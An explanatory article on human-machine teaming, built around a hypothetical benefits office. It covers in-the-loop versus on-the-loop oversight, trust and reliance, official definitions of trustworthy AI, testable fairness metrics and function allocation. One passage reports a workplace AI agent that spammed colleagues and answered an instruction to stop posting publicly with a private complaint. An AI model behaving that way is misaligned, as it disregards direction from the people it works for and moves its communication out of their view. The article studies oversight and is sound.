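# Human-machine teaming in AI systems: who does what at each stage, and what makes the result trustworthy

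## People and machines in the life of an AI system

Human-machine teaming is the practice of dividing work between people and AI systems, and the research field that studies how to do it well. An AI system here means software that turns data into predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Researchers have written about AI as a teammate for human operators since at least the 1990s, and companies now sell office software as AI teammates. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as examples.

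A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one AI system that work towards a shared goal and depend on each other. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) adds that each member has its own role. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report mainly about military uses, does not count them as team members, because their capabilities do not interlock with the soldier's. "Shared goal" is the weaker part of the definition. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) asks what it would mean to share a goal with an AI system, and finds the existing definitions too abstract to help. A modest reading is that people choose the goal and set the system up so that its output serves that goal.

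In a hypothetical example, a public office receives 1,000 benefit claims a week. It has bought an AI tool that scores each claim on how likely it is to have something wrong with it and flags the 100 with the highest scores. A caseworker reads every flagged claim and decides whether to pay it, refuse it or ask for more documents. The office pays the other 900 without anyone reading them. The caseworkers depend on the tool to choose which claims they read, and the tool learned from caseworkers' past decisions.

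### Four stages of the work

The first stage is collecting data, which people typically label. For example, experienced caseworkers go through old claims and mark which ones contained an error. A machine can choose what they label next. In active learning, the software repeatedly sends them the examples on which its current predictions are least certain. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives active learning as one common meaning of "human in the loop".

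During training, the machine adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, which no person could do by hand. People look for cases where the model fails. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, wants the people who will later work with a system to try to trick or "break" it during training. In the benefits office, they might give the tool honest but unusual claims, such as one from a claimant with three part-time jobs, or two from twins at the same address.

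Deployment means putting the trained system to use in a particular place. People set its limits. Someone in the office decided that the tool would flag 100 claims rather than 300 and would never refuse a claim by itself. The machine then runs on every new case and records its scores.

In decision-making, the machine usually recommends and the person decides. In 18 of the 54 experiments on human-AI teams that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the human participants' job was to accept or reject an AI recommendation and make the final decision. The caseworkers have this job too. Their decisions in this last stage may later be used in the first, as training data for the next version of the tool.

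Different organisations often handle different stages. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The software company that sold the tool is the provider and did most of the training. The benefits office, as the deployer, knows its claimants far better than the company does but may know very little about how the company built the model.

### In the loop and on the loop

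Baum and Laux note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for the annotator in active learning and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, although the two affect outcomes very differently. They propose a causal test of whether an output takes effect if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop when no output can take effect without that person's contribution, and on the loop when the system produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

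A judge who receives a risk score about a prisoner is in the loop for the parole decision, since there is no decision until the judge makes one. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard is on the loop, because the robots keep navigating and picking items whether or not the operator intervenes.

A small change in procedure can move a person from being in the loop to being on the loop. Suppose the benefits office lets the tool draft refusal letters. If a caseworker must approve each letter before it goes out, the caseworker is in the loop, even if approval has become routine. If each letter goes out after 48 hours unless a caseworker objects, the caseworker is on the loop. These arrangements are one step apart on older scales that rank systems by how much authority the machine has, but their effects differ sharply when half the staff are ill for a week. Letters that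 no caseworker has read are held back under the approval rule but sent to claimants under the objection rule.

The answer also depends on the process. Caseworkers are in the loop for the 100 flagged claims, but nobody is for the other 900, which the office pays by default. If the office advertised "a human in the loop", the description would be true for only a tenth of its decisions.

A person on the loop can exercise control at different times. The warehouse operator can step in while the robots are moving. A supervisor who reads the week's log on Friday cannot recall a letter sent on Tuesday, and can only change how the tool behaves the following week. If all letters wait for the Friday review, the supervisor can still stop each one, and Baum and Laux treat this as real-time control with a delay. A manager who sets the threshold for flagging exercises control in advance, if the manager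 also checks the results and revises the threshold. Baum and Laux think control in advance may still work for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little direction, even when they act too quickly and too often for a person to monitor.

A person can hold any of these positions without paying attention. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but checks nothing. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "overseer" for a person who is prepared and placed to monitor the system and to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They class this as an on-the-loop role, which affects how one reads the legal duties. A caseworker can also serve as overseer, but she is then judging work that includes her own. Where an office cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux suggest a separate reviewer who looks at patterns across many cases.

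A caseworker's trust in an AI tool is her willingness to depend on it when something is at risk. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of those who run it, that justify depending on it, such as accuracy or security. Reliance is what she does with the output, whatever she feels about it. Tielman and colleagues separate trust from reliance because trust is only one of the things that determine reliance. The caseworker may follow a tool she doubts because the queue is long, or she may follow it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Too much trust will lead her to use the tool where it performs badly, and too little will lead her to ignore it where it performs well. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Neither a survey that finds high trust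 among staff nor a log that shows they followed most of the recommendations is evidence of appropriate reliance.

### The dispute over the word "team"

People have long disagreed about whether any of this counts as teamwork. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement back some sixty years, to J. C. R. Licklider, who pictured the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, whose rival programme of 1962 was for computers to augment what people can do.

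Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, mostly care about what a machine must be like for people to coordinate with it. In influential 2014 work on joint activity between people and robots, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued that a machine should be observable, so that people can see its status and what it is about to do. It should also be predictable enough for people to plan around it, and directable, so that they can change its course. The best reason for these requirements is that people who depend on each other's work have to anticipate each other, and a person cannot anticipate a machine whose state is hidden. The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will not outperform a person or an AI system alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions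 based on its input, and control it in time.

The word "teammate" is open to objection, because good tools are also predictable and directable. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "active appliances", and asked whether the promised perfect teammate would leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". The committee conceded that AI systems in 2022 fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate, but it kept the word as a target for designers. It also denied that calling a person and a machine a team makes them equal in authority, and pointed out that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals.

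The critics' strongest argument concerns responsibility. A tool has an owner and a user, so when it does harm, people know whom to hold responsible. Calling a machine a teammate suggests that it carries part of the responsibility, which it cannot do. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson raise a related objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and that a designed commercial product is at best a fake peer. Respect for human dignity and the principle of transparency may require people to distinguish such products from real peers.

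The word "tool" describes some current AI systems poorly because they act without waiting for instructions. Qadri and colleagues, at Google, studied one such agent, which over 20 teams in a large technology company had added to their chats and documents. It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bug reports, and it left so many mistaken comments on one team's documents that developers spent part of a morning dealing with them. The deployers of such an agent have to decide what it may do unprompted, much as they would with a new colleague, and several interviewees thought it should earn its autonomy gradually.

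The same study also gives the critics some support. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and a member spoke of its "soul". When an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking in a public channel, it sent back a private complaint, and another participant concluded: "It has a feeling." Others flatly refused to call the agent a teammate. The evidence comes from 17 interviews at one company, whose developers built the agent and co-wrote the paper, although separate researchers ran the interviews. The developers had also instructed the agent to be friendly and sociable, so some of the irritation may have been about its emojis more than its role as a teammate. Still, attributing feelings to office software is close to what Shneiderman feared.

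The word "team" has a more practical drawback for anyone reading the research, because it covers very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli sorted their experiments by features such as who leads and how the members depend on each other, and found five main types of team. Some participants were choosing whether to accept a label for a picture, while others were playing a football video game alongside the machine. A finding about the players may not apply to the benefits office at all. It is safer to judge a study by what the people and the machine did than by whether they were called a team.

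Wood offers a third image, mainly with weapons in mind, in which people should see themselves as handlers of an autonomous and opaque system, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than as its users or equals. Handlers are involved from training onwards, when they learn what data the system has been given and what makes it fail. At deployment, they judge whether conditions are safe enough to let it act, and they answer for the outcome. Afterwards, they help the technicians find out what went wrong. Wood argues that people will handle AI systems more carefully if they view them as collaborators with some independence, though he does not claim that the systems are agents in the philosophical sense.

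His best reason is that familiarity can help people notice problems when explanation can't. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network produces a given output, just as nobody can see into a dog's mind, yet a pet's owner often knows when something is wrong. Training also shapes how a dog does a task. When told to fetch, a hunting retriever bolts over every obstacle, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Someone who hadn't seen the training and watched only one easy fetch might not know which kind of dog he had.

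Wood lists several ways the comparison fails. A dog makes its own mistakes, whereas one faulty model running on many machines can repeat the same mistake on all of them. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Baum and Laux raise what may be a more serious objection, though they do not direct it at Wood. They describe a clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that her sense of danger has come to match its model. Her thorough familiarity with the system makes her less able to notice what it misses. Wood presents his proposal as a sketch and reports no experiment comparing handlers with ordinary operators, so it remains an open question how much familiarity is too much.

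The benefits office faces a plainer obstacle because it bought its tool ready-made and cannot sit in on the training. Wood says that one cannot simply buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, and that the same is true of AI. But the office could ask the provider what data the tool was trained on, and have its caseworkers spend a few weeks before launch trying to make the tool fail on old claims whose correct outcome they know. That would give them part of what a handler has, and they would still bring their own idea of what a suspicious claim looks like.

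## What makes an AI system trustworthy

To judge whether the tool deserves her trust, a caseworker has to know which of its properties matter. Official answers have come from an expert group that advised the European Commission, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The answers overlap, but a system could satisfy one and fall short of another.

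### The official definitions

The European definition is the broadest. The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body, in 2018, and the group presented its guidelines the following April. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it has to meet seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system.
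- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan in case it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, checks its quality and controls who sees it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are and why it decided as it did.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
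- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers the effects on society, future generations and other living beings.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

These are too general to check, so the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turns them into questions. They include whether there is a procedure for handling low-confidence results, whether users could come to over-rely on the system, and whether the organisation can trace which data led to a given recommendation. The group suggests that developers, lawyers and managers answer these questions together with procurement officers and front-line staff, who would include the caseworkers.

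Most of the questions are about whether a process exists. The benefits office could truthfully answer that it has measures to keep its training data complete and representative, and still have poor data. The list has no pass mark, and it explicitly does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. It also uses "human in the loop" more loosely than Baum and Laux do, for any arrangement in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle. An office that used the 48-hour objection rule for refusal letters could tick "human in the loop", although its caseworkers would only be on the loop.

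NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework for managing the risks of AI, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system is "valid and reliable", meaning it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It does not endanger people, property or the environment, and it can withstand attacks and unexpected events. It is accountable and transparent, and people can explain how it works and interpret what it produces. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which requires its builders and operators to manage harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for all the others. It also singles out accountability and transparency, because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is secure or fair.

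NIST separates three ideas that the European group puts under transparency. Transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision, in terms that mean something to the user. In the benefits office, a log entry would provide transparency by showing that the tool gave a claim a high score and flagged it. A description of how the model combines income, rent and household size would help with explainability. A note telling the caseworker that the declared rent is higher than the declared income would make the flag interpretable. But NIST lists no environmental requirement, and it treats human oversight as part of the setting in which a system works rather than as a separate characteristic.

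NIST is revising the framework. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a NIST plan to apply the same characteristics to critical infrastructure, where operators may need a system that behaves identically every time and fails safely. Sheh and Stanley are asking those operators where practical guidance is missing, which suggests that the general list leaves a good deal for each sector to work out.

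ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", rather than by listing its components. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee for information technology, arrived at this wording by collecting existing material on trustworthiness and looking for common elements. ISO/IEC meant the vocabulary to cover organisations as well as their products, so it can be applied to a software company as well as to its tool.

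The definition usefully makes verification part of trustworthiness. An excellent tool that nobody outside the company can check does not qualify. The definition's weak part is "expectations", because different stakeholders expect different things. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, reports that the related standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or think themselves affected. That includes claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers. Expectations can also be too low. A bad system may meet the expectations of claimants who have learned to expect long delays. Holistic AI's summary of the standard names some characteristics, including reliability, security, privacy and usability, but not fairness.

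Even within the ISO/IEC documents, the same word can have more than one meaning. The online compilation *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* includes one definition of autonomy as the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention, and another as the ability to change one's own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A benefits tool that scores claims all night is autonomous only under the first definition. Buyers who ask for a property by name should therefore say which definition they mean.

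None of these documents is binding by itself. The EU's AI Act is law, but its preamble mentions the seven European requirements as non-binding principles, and the Act sets its own duties separately. Organisations adopt NIST's framework voluntarily, and an ISO/IEC specification binds only those who agree to it, unless a law refers to it. The benefits office could make any of them binding by writing it into its contract with the provider. But a clause saying that the tool must be "trustworthy" would be very hard to enforce, and the standards bodies don't supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope.

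### Why the properties conflict

An organisation often has to give up some of one property to get more of another. NIST's examples include models that predict more accurately but are harder to interpret, and privacy protection that makes a model less accurate when data are sparse. Such protection often blurs or removes detail, and there is little data on a small group to begin with, so the loss of accuracy may fall mainly on that group and make the model less fair.

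The benefits office would face similar conflicts. To find out whether the tool flags disabled claimants too often, the office must record who is disabled, which a strict privacy policy would forbid. Publishing exactly what triggers a flag would make it easier for honest claimants to contest mistakes, but it could also show dishonest ones how to avoid detection.

Measurement can show how large such a conflict is but cannot settle it. A test might find that a simpler model, whose reasons caseworkers can follow, misses five more errors a week than a complicated one, but the office would still have to decide whether understandable reasons are worth the extra missed errors. NIST holds that the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting, so it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Standards of fairness also differ between cultures and uses, and some failures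 do far more harm than others. A rate of false alarms that is tolerable in a tumour scan, where a second scan can correct the mistake, may be too high for a system that stops people's rent money.

The danger is that an organisation will choose whatever threshold its system already meets. NIST asks organisations to resolve trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI wants them to document each trade-off, but neither can compel them to do so. NIST does not accept that a good result on one property can make up for a bad result on another. It regards a highly secure but unfair system as undesirable, and describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

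### Objections to the term

Some critics object to the very idea of "trustworthy AI". AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019), written with members of a Swiss research group, made this objection while the European guidelines were still a draft. The philosopher Mark Ryan developed a version of it in *In AI We Trust* (2020). On some accounts, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, and on others it means expecting them to honour an obligation for which they can answer. Software has no goodwill and cannot answer for anything. An AI system can meet a less demanding account, on which trust is only a rational prediction that something will perform well, but Ryan thinks this describes reliance, the attitude people have towards a bridge or a clock. He concludes that people should place their trust in those who build and run AI systems.

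Ryan's argument is a serious objection to the European guidelines. As Wood points out, the expert group borrowed a definition of trust that includes beliefs about benevolence and integrity, and then did little to develop it. It is unclear what benevolence would mean for a claims-scoring tool. The objection is weaker against the National Academies committee's definition, which comes from research on automation and describes trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. That definition does not require the agent to care about her. It also distinguishes trust from reliance, so the two words still have different meanings, although the committee notes that many studies treat them as the same.

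This does not refute Ryan's point about where responsibility lies, and one can accept that point and still use the word "trustworthy". A claimant who has never seen the tool mostly trusts the office. If the tool wrongly stops her payment, she needs an official who will correct the mistake and answer for it. This is a good reason to include the conduct of the provider and deployer in any assessment of trustworthiness.

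Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, made a more political complaint in the newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He called trustworthy AI a marketing story that industry had invented. By his account, industry representatives far outnumbered ethicists on the group, and the "red lines" he had helped draft, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, were softened. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere at the time. Some prohibitions did later become law in the AI Act, and a term's vague origin does not discredit every later use of it. But Metzinger's suspicion fits the self-assessment list rather well, because an organisation can fill it in privately, without passing any test, and then announce that it has carried out an assessment for trustworthy AI.

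In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk in the AI Act. Officials and experts judge whether a risk is acceptable by weighing harms and benefits across society, but individuals give or withhold trust for reasons that include their past experience of the institution. The public as a whole may therefore accept a tool that wrongly stops a small share of payments, while a claimant whose circumstances make her much more likely to be affected has good reason not to trust it.

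A regulator could argue that it has to allow or forbid a product, and that it can assess risk but not the feelings of millions of people. That seems a good reason to regulate by risk, but a poor reason to call the result "trustworthy". NIST distinguishes trustworthiness from risk when it recommends that organisations weigh trustworthiness characteristics together with risks, costs and benefits before they deploy a system.

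### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues, gives the term a narrower meaning that avoids some of these problems. It defines a "contract" as a stated commitment about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she believes the system will keep it and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. Her trust is warranted when it results from the system's ability to keep the contract.

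The causal condition matters because a person can be right by luck. Suppose the tool catches most errors, and a caseworker trusts it because the screens look professional and her manager likes it. She would trust it just as much if the provider replaced it with a much worse model behind the same screens, so her trust is unwarranted even while the tool is good. A colleague who reads the results of a monthly check, and would trust the tool less if they got worse, has warranted trust in it.

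Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when a person can see how the system reasons and finds that it matches what she considers good reasoning. It is extrinsic when she relies on evidence of how the system behaves, such as test results or an expert's verdict. The office has little access to the inside of a tool it bought ready-made, so it will depend mostly on extrinsic trust.

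On this account, a tool can only be called trustworthy in relation to what it is supposed to do. The same tool might be trustworthy for finding arithmetical mistakes and useless for finding undeclared partners. Trustworthiness in this sense also doesn't depend on whether the commitment is worth keeping. A tool contracted to flag every claimant with a foreign surname would be trustworthy if it did so reliably, even though the contract would be abominable.

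Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's *A Multidimensional Conception and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021) helps with this last problem. As Wood describes their work, they studied how ordinary people use trust-related words and found four groups of meanings: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the other two moral trust. People usually mean performance trust when they talk about machines, and both kinds when they talk about other people.

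Wood uses a military example to show why a single score cannot cover both performance and ethics. One targeting system finds and hits enemy vehicles very reliably but takes no account of nearby civilians. A second hits fewer vehicles because its designers built in safeguards that make it hold fire. The safeguards lower its performance score and raise its ethics score, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight someone gives each. Different users would choose different weights. Wood imagines a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit finds trustworthy but a peacekeeping force does not.

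In the benefits office, the provider could improve the tool's record by having it focus on people who fill in forms badly. The tool would find more errors, but it would also direct more suspicion at people with poor literacy. An overall score of 80 out of 100 might go up after this change, and someone reading the score would not know why. Malle and Ullman's findings concern how people talk and think about trust, so they cannot show which properties a good system needs. They are a reason to ask about performance and morality separately, and to be wary of a survey that asks staff for one number. Sincerity is easier to attribute to the provider than to the tool. The question is whether the company told the office about the weaknesses it knew of.

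### From a property to a testable claim

"Reliable" and "fair" become useful to the office when someone turns them into claims that could turn out to be false. This takes seven decisions:

1. Choose one property and say which definition applies.
2. Write a claim about the system that names the cases, the conditions and the period it covers.
3. Choose a metric, which is the quantity to measure.
4. Set a threshold that separates passing from failing, before anyone sees the results.
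5. Name who sets the threshold and answers for it.
6. Decide what evidence will count.
7. Fix the stage of the work at which to check the claim, and when to check it again.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI warns that accuracy may not be the most suitable metric. Suppose that 80 of the benefits office's 1,000 weekly claims contain an error, and that the tool flags 100 claims, including 60 of those 80. It classifies 940 claims correctly, so it is 94% accurate. A tool that never flagged anything would still be 92% accurate. The office bought the tool to find errors, so a better metric is the share of errors it finds, which is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

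The fifth decision is partly about who bears the consequences. The provider knows what the model can do, but it does not know how much a missed error would harm the office, and it has a product to sell. On fairness, the expert group asks whether the organisation considered more than one definition and consulted the affected communities. On evidence, NIST recommends realistic test cases that represent the expected conditions of use, and says that results may be broken down for different parts of the data. The table illustrates both properties with invented thresholds.

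| Decision | Reliable | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The tool performs as required, for a given time and under given conditions | Claimants whose claims are correct face a similar chance of a check, whatever their pattern of income |
| Claim | In every 12-week period of the first year, while benefit rules stay the same, the tool finds most claims that contain an error | Over the same periods, correct claims from people with irregular incomes are not much likelier to get a flag than other correct claims |
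| Metric | Share of claims with an error that the tool flags | Share of correct claims that the tool flags, compared between the two groups |
| Threshold | At least 70% | At most twice as high in one group as in the other |
| Who sets it | The head of payments, after hearing from caseworkers | The head of the office, with claimants' representatives |
| Evidence | A second reader's verdict on flagged claims and on a random sample of the rest | The same verdicts, separated by group |
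| Stage | Before launch, on old claims; then every 12 weeks in use | The same, and again whenever the provider changes the model |

The table's definition of reliability follows the ISO/IEC wording that NIST adopts, which is why the claim mentions a period and the benefit rules. If the rules change, the old result no longer supports the claim.

The office normally pays the 900 unflagged claims without reading them, so it doesn't know how many errors the tool misses. To measure the tool's reliability, it has to read a random sample of those claims. The second reader should get flagged and unflagged claims mixed together, without the scores, because a reader who knows that the tool flagged a claim may go looking for something wrong with it.

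Suppose the office reads 50 unflagged claims a week for 12 weeks and finds errors in 13 of the 600. That is about 2.2%, which suggests about 234 missed errors among the period's 10,800 unflagged claims. The tool flagged 1,200 claims, 720 of them with an error, so the office's best estimate is that it found 720 of 954 errors, or 75%, comfortably above the threshold. But because 13 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed errors runs from about 1.3% to 3.7%. The tool may have found as many as 84% of the errors or as few as 64%, so the office cannot yet say that it has passed. If the error rate stayed the same, the office would need to read about 200 unflagged claims a week to be reasonably sure, twice as many as the tool flags. It may decide that this is too much work and accept weaker evidence, but it should then state that in its claim about the tool.

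Fairness raises a different difficulty. Suppose that 200 of the weekly claims come from people with irregular incomes and that 40 of these contain an error, often because the forms are harder to fill in. The other 800 claims also include 40 with an error. The tool flags 50 claims from each group, and 30 of each 50 contain an error. The tool treats the groups identically on two reasonable definitions of fairness, because in each group it finds 75% of the errors and 60% of its flags are correct.

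It still fails the claim in the table. Among people with irregular incomes, it flags 20 of the 160 correct claims, or 12.5%. In the other group, it flags 20 of 760, or 2.6%. Someone with an irregular income whose claim is correct is therefore nearly five times as likely as someone in the other group to have a caseworker hold up the payment.

A better provider could reduce the number of false flags but could not remove this conflict. If the tool finds the same share of errors in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often in both, it must produce the same number of false flags per actual error in each group. The group with more errors per correct claim will then have a larger share of its correct claims flagged. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same error rate or the tool raises no false flags.

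The office could set a stricter cut-off for people with irregular incomes, so that the tool flags fewer of them, and accept that it will miss more of their errors. It could simplify the form, which might lower their error rate. Or it could keep paying flagged claimants while it checks their claims, so that a false flag does them much less harm, and then argue for a looser cut-off. The claimants' representatives might well prefer the last option, though the head of payments might not.

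## Deciding who does what

Before the benefits office tested how well its tool finds errors, someone had decided that the tool would look for errors but not refuse claims. Engineers call this kind of decision "function allocation" and have published methods for it since the early 1950s, long before anyone could compare the results of hundreds of experiments.

### Lists and levels

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared the abilities of people and machines to help the designers of American air traffic control. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, generalising from particular cases, and using judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

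To use such a list, a designer breaks the job into tasks, works out which ability each task needs, and gives the task to either the human or the machine, whichever is better at it. In the benefits office, the machine would check the arithmetic on all 1,000 weekly claims, and a caseworker would decide whether a claimant's account of a family break-up is believable.

The 1951 list is out of date. It treats drawing general rules from particular cases as a human strength, but the office bought its tool to draw such rules from thousands of old claims. A designer could update the list by measuring people and machines again, but the assumption that the tasks are separate is harder to fix. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) repeats an old observation from organisation theory that taking the assignment of tasks literally makes coordination problems disappear on paper. The office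 still has those problems, because someone has to tell the tool what the caseworker learned on the phone.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale in 1978. It has ten levels, usually given in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
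4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to in that case.
10. It decides and acts on everything without regard to the person.

A designer uses the scale by naming one decision and choosing a level for it. The approval rule for refusal letters is at level 5 and the 48-hour objection rule is at level 6, so the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls between them. From level 7 upwards, a caseworker can only try to undo what the computer has already done.

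The scale works well for a single decision, but most systems involve several. The tool chooses which claims the caseworkers read and then shows them its choice, so that decision is at level 7. It gives no opinion on whether to pay a flagged claim, so that decision is at level 1. Averaging the two to call the whole system "level 4" would describe neither decision.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this by setting a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The designer picks a provisional level for each function and asks what it would do to the people involved. It might overload them, leave them unaware of what is going on, make them complacent or let their skills decay. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how costly its mistakes would be, and adjusts the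 levels. An invented version for the benefits office might look like this:

| Function | Arrangement | Level of automation | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The tool collects the form, payroll records and rent records | High | Caseworkers stop noticing out-of-date records |
| Analysing it | The tool scores every claim | High | Caseworkers get less practice at spotting errors |
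| Choosing what to do | A caseworker decides on each flagged claim | Low | The queue grows when staff are ill |
| Doing it | The tool drafts a letter and sends it once a caseworker approves | Medium | Approval becomes routine |

The office keeps automation of the third function low because a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) describes a similar framework from 2007, in which machines acquire and analyse information but automation of decisions is moderate. In simulations, the framework improved operators' performance and situational awareness.

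The allocation can also change during the work. A system might take over more tasks when it detects that its operator is overloaded, and Begum and Aqlan describe several such designs. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked on such systems for years, warn that it is hard to know what to adjust and when, and harder to predict how a change will affect everything else. If the benefits tool flagged fewer claims whenever staff were ill, the queue would stay short, but more errors would get through and the caseworkers might not notice.

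The evidence for choosing between these methods is limited. Begum and Aqlan mapped 149 papers on the subject but found only 17 suitable for close analysis, and researchers had tested several of the proposed frameworks only in simulation.

### Work that changes when a machine joins it

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that such methods rest on a false idea of substitution, in which a designer can hand part of a person's work to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. They argued that automation changes the work by giving people new tasks, such as setting the machine up, interpreting its output and noticing when it has gone wrong, and new weaknesses.

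This can happen even to a task that nobody reassigned. Suppose that before the benefits office introduced the tool, caseworkers read a random selection of claims, 8% of which contained an error. Now they read only flagged claims, 60% of which contain one. Their official task is still to judge the claim in front of them. But after a year of reading mostly faulty claims, a caseworker may come to think that most claimants make mistakes or lie, and she may judge honest claimants more harshly.

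The objection is stronger against Fitts's list than against the 2000 model, which requires designers to consider how automation will affect people. But in that model, designers use those effects mainly to decide whether to raise or lower the level of automation. The model gives them less help with designing how the person and the machine will work together once the level is set.

Johnson and colleagues offer a method for deciding who does what, called coactive design. Its main tool is an interdependence table. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the capacities each one requires, such as knowledge, senses or skills. The designer then considers different arrangements, each with one party performing the step and the others supporting it, and colours each cell.

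For the performer, green means able to do the step, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means partly able, and red means unable. The colours have different meanings for a supporter. Green means its help could make the work more efficient, yellow that it could make the work more reliable, and orange that it supplies something the performer cannot do without. Red means it cannot help. Here are three invented rows for the benefits office:

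| Step | Tool performs | Caseworker supports | Caseworker performs | Tool supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the claimant to payroll records | Yellow: confuses similar names | Yellow: confirms doubtful matches | Green | Green: searches faster |
| Read the landlord's letter | Orange: reads only typed letters | Orange: types in handwritten ones | Yellow: sometimes misses a figure | Yellow: highlights figures in typed letters |
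| Ask the claimant about a discrepancy | Red: cannot contact claimants | Not applicable | Green | Red: cannot help |

The table shows that a caseworker could make the tool's name-matching more reliable, which a designer who used only Fitts's list might overlook. The designer has to decide whether to support her in doing this, and how. The tool would have to show her which matches are doubtful (observability), apply a stable rule for what counts as doubtful so that she can plan her day around it (predictability), and accept her correction and score the claim again (directability). Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each and no more, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

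Each remedy may create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way, while the dog then relies on the person to tell it where to go. If caseworkers confirm doubtful matches, those claims have to wait for a caseworker, and someone has to decide what happens on public holidays. The designer therefore goes through the table again after each change.

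The method takes a lot of work, and the table depends on people filling it in honestly. A provider may colour its own tool green where a caseworker would have chosen yellow. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their results in a 26-team competition to control simulated disaster-response robots, but a single contest cannot show how much of a team's result came from the method and how much from the team's talent.

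### Augmentation and synergy

An office can fill in all these tables carefully and still have a team that performs worse than the AI system alone. To check for this, researchers compare the scores of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. They call the result augmentation if the team does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the system alone.

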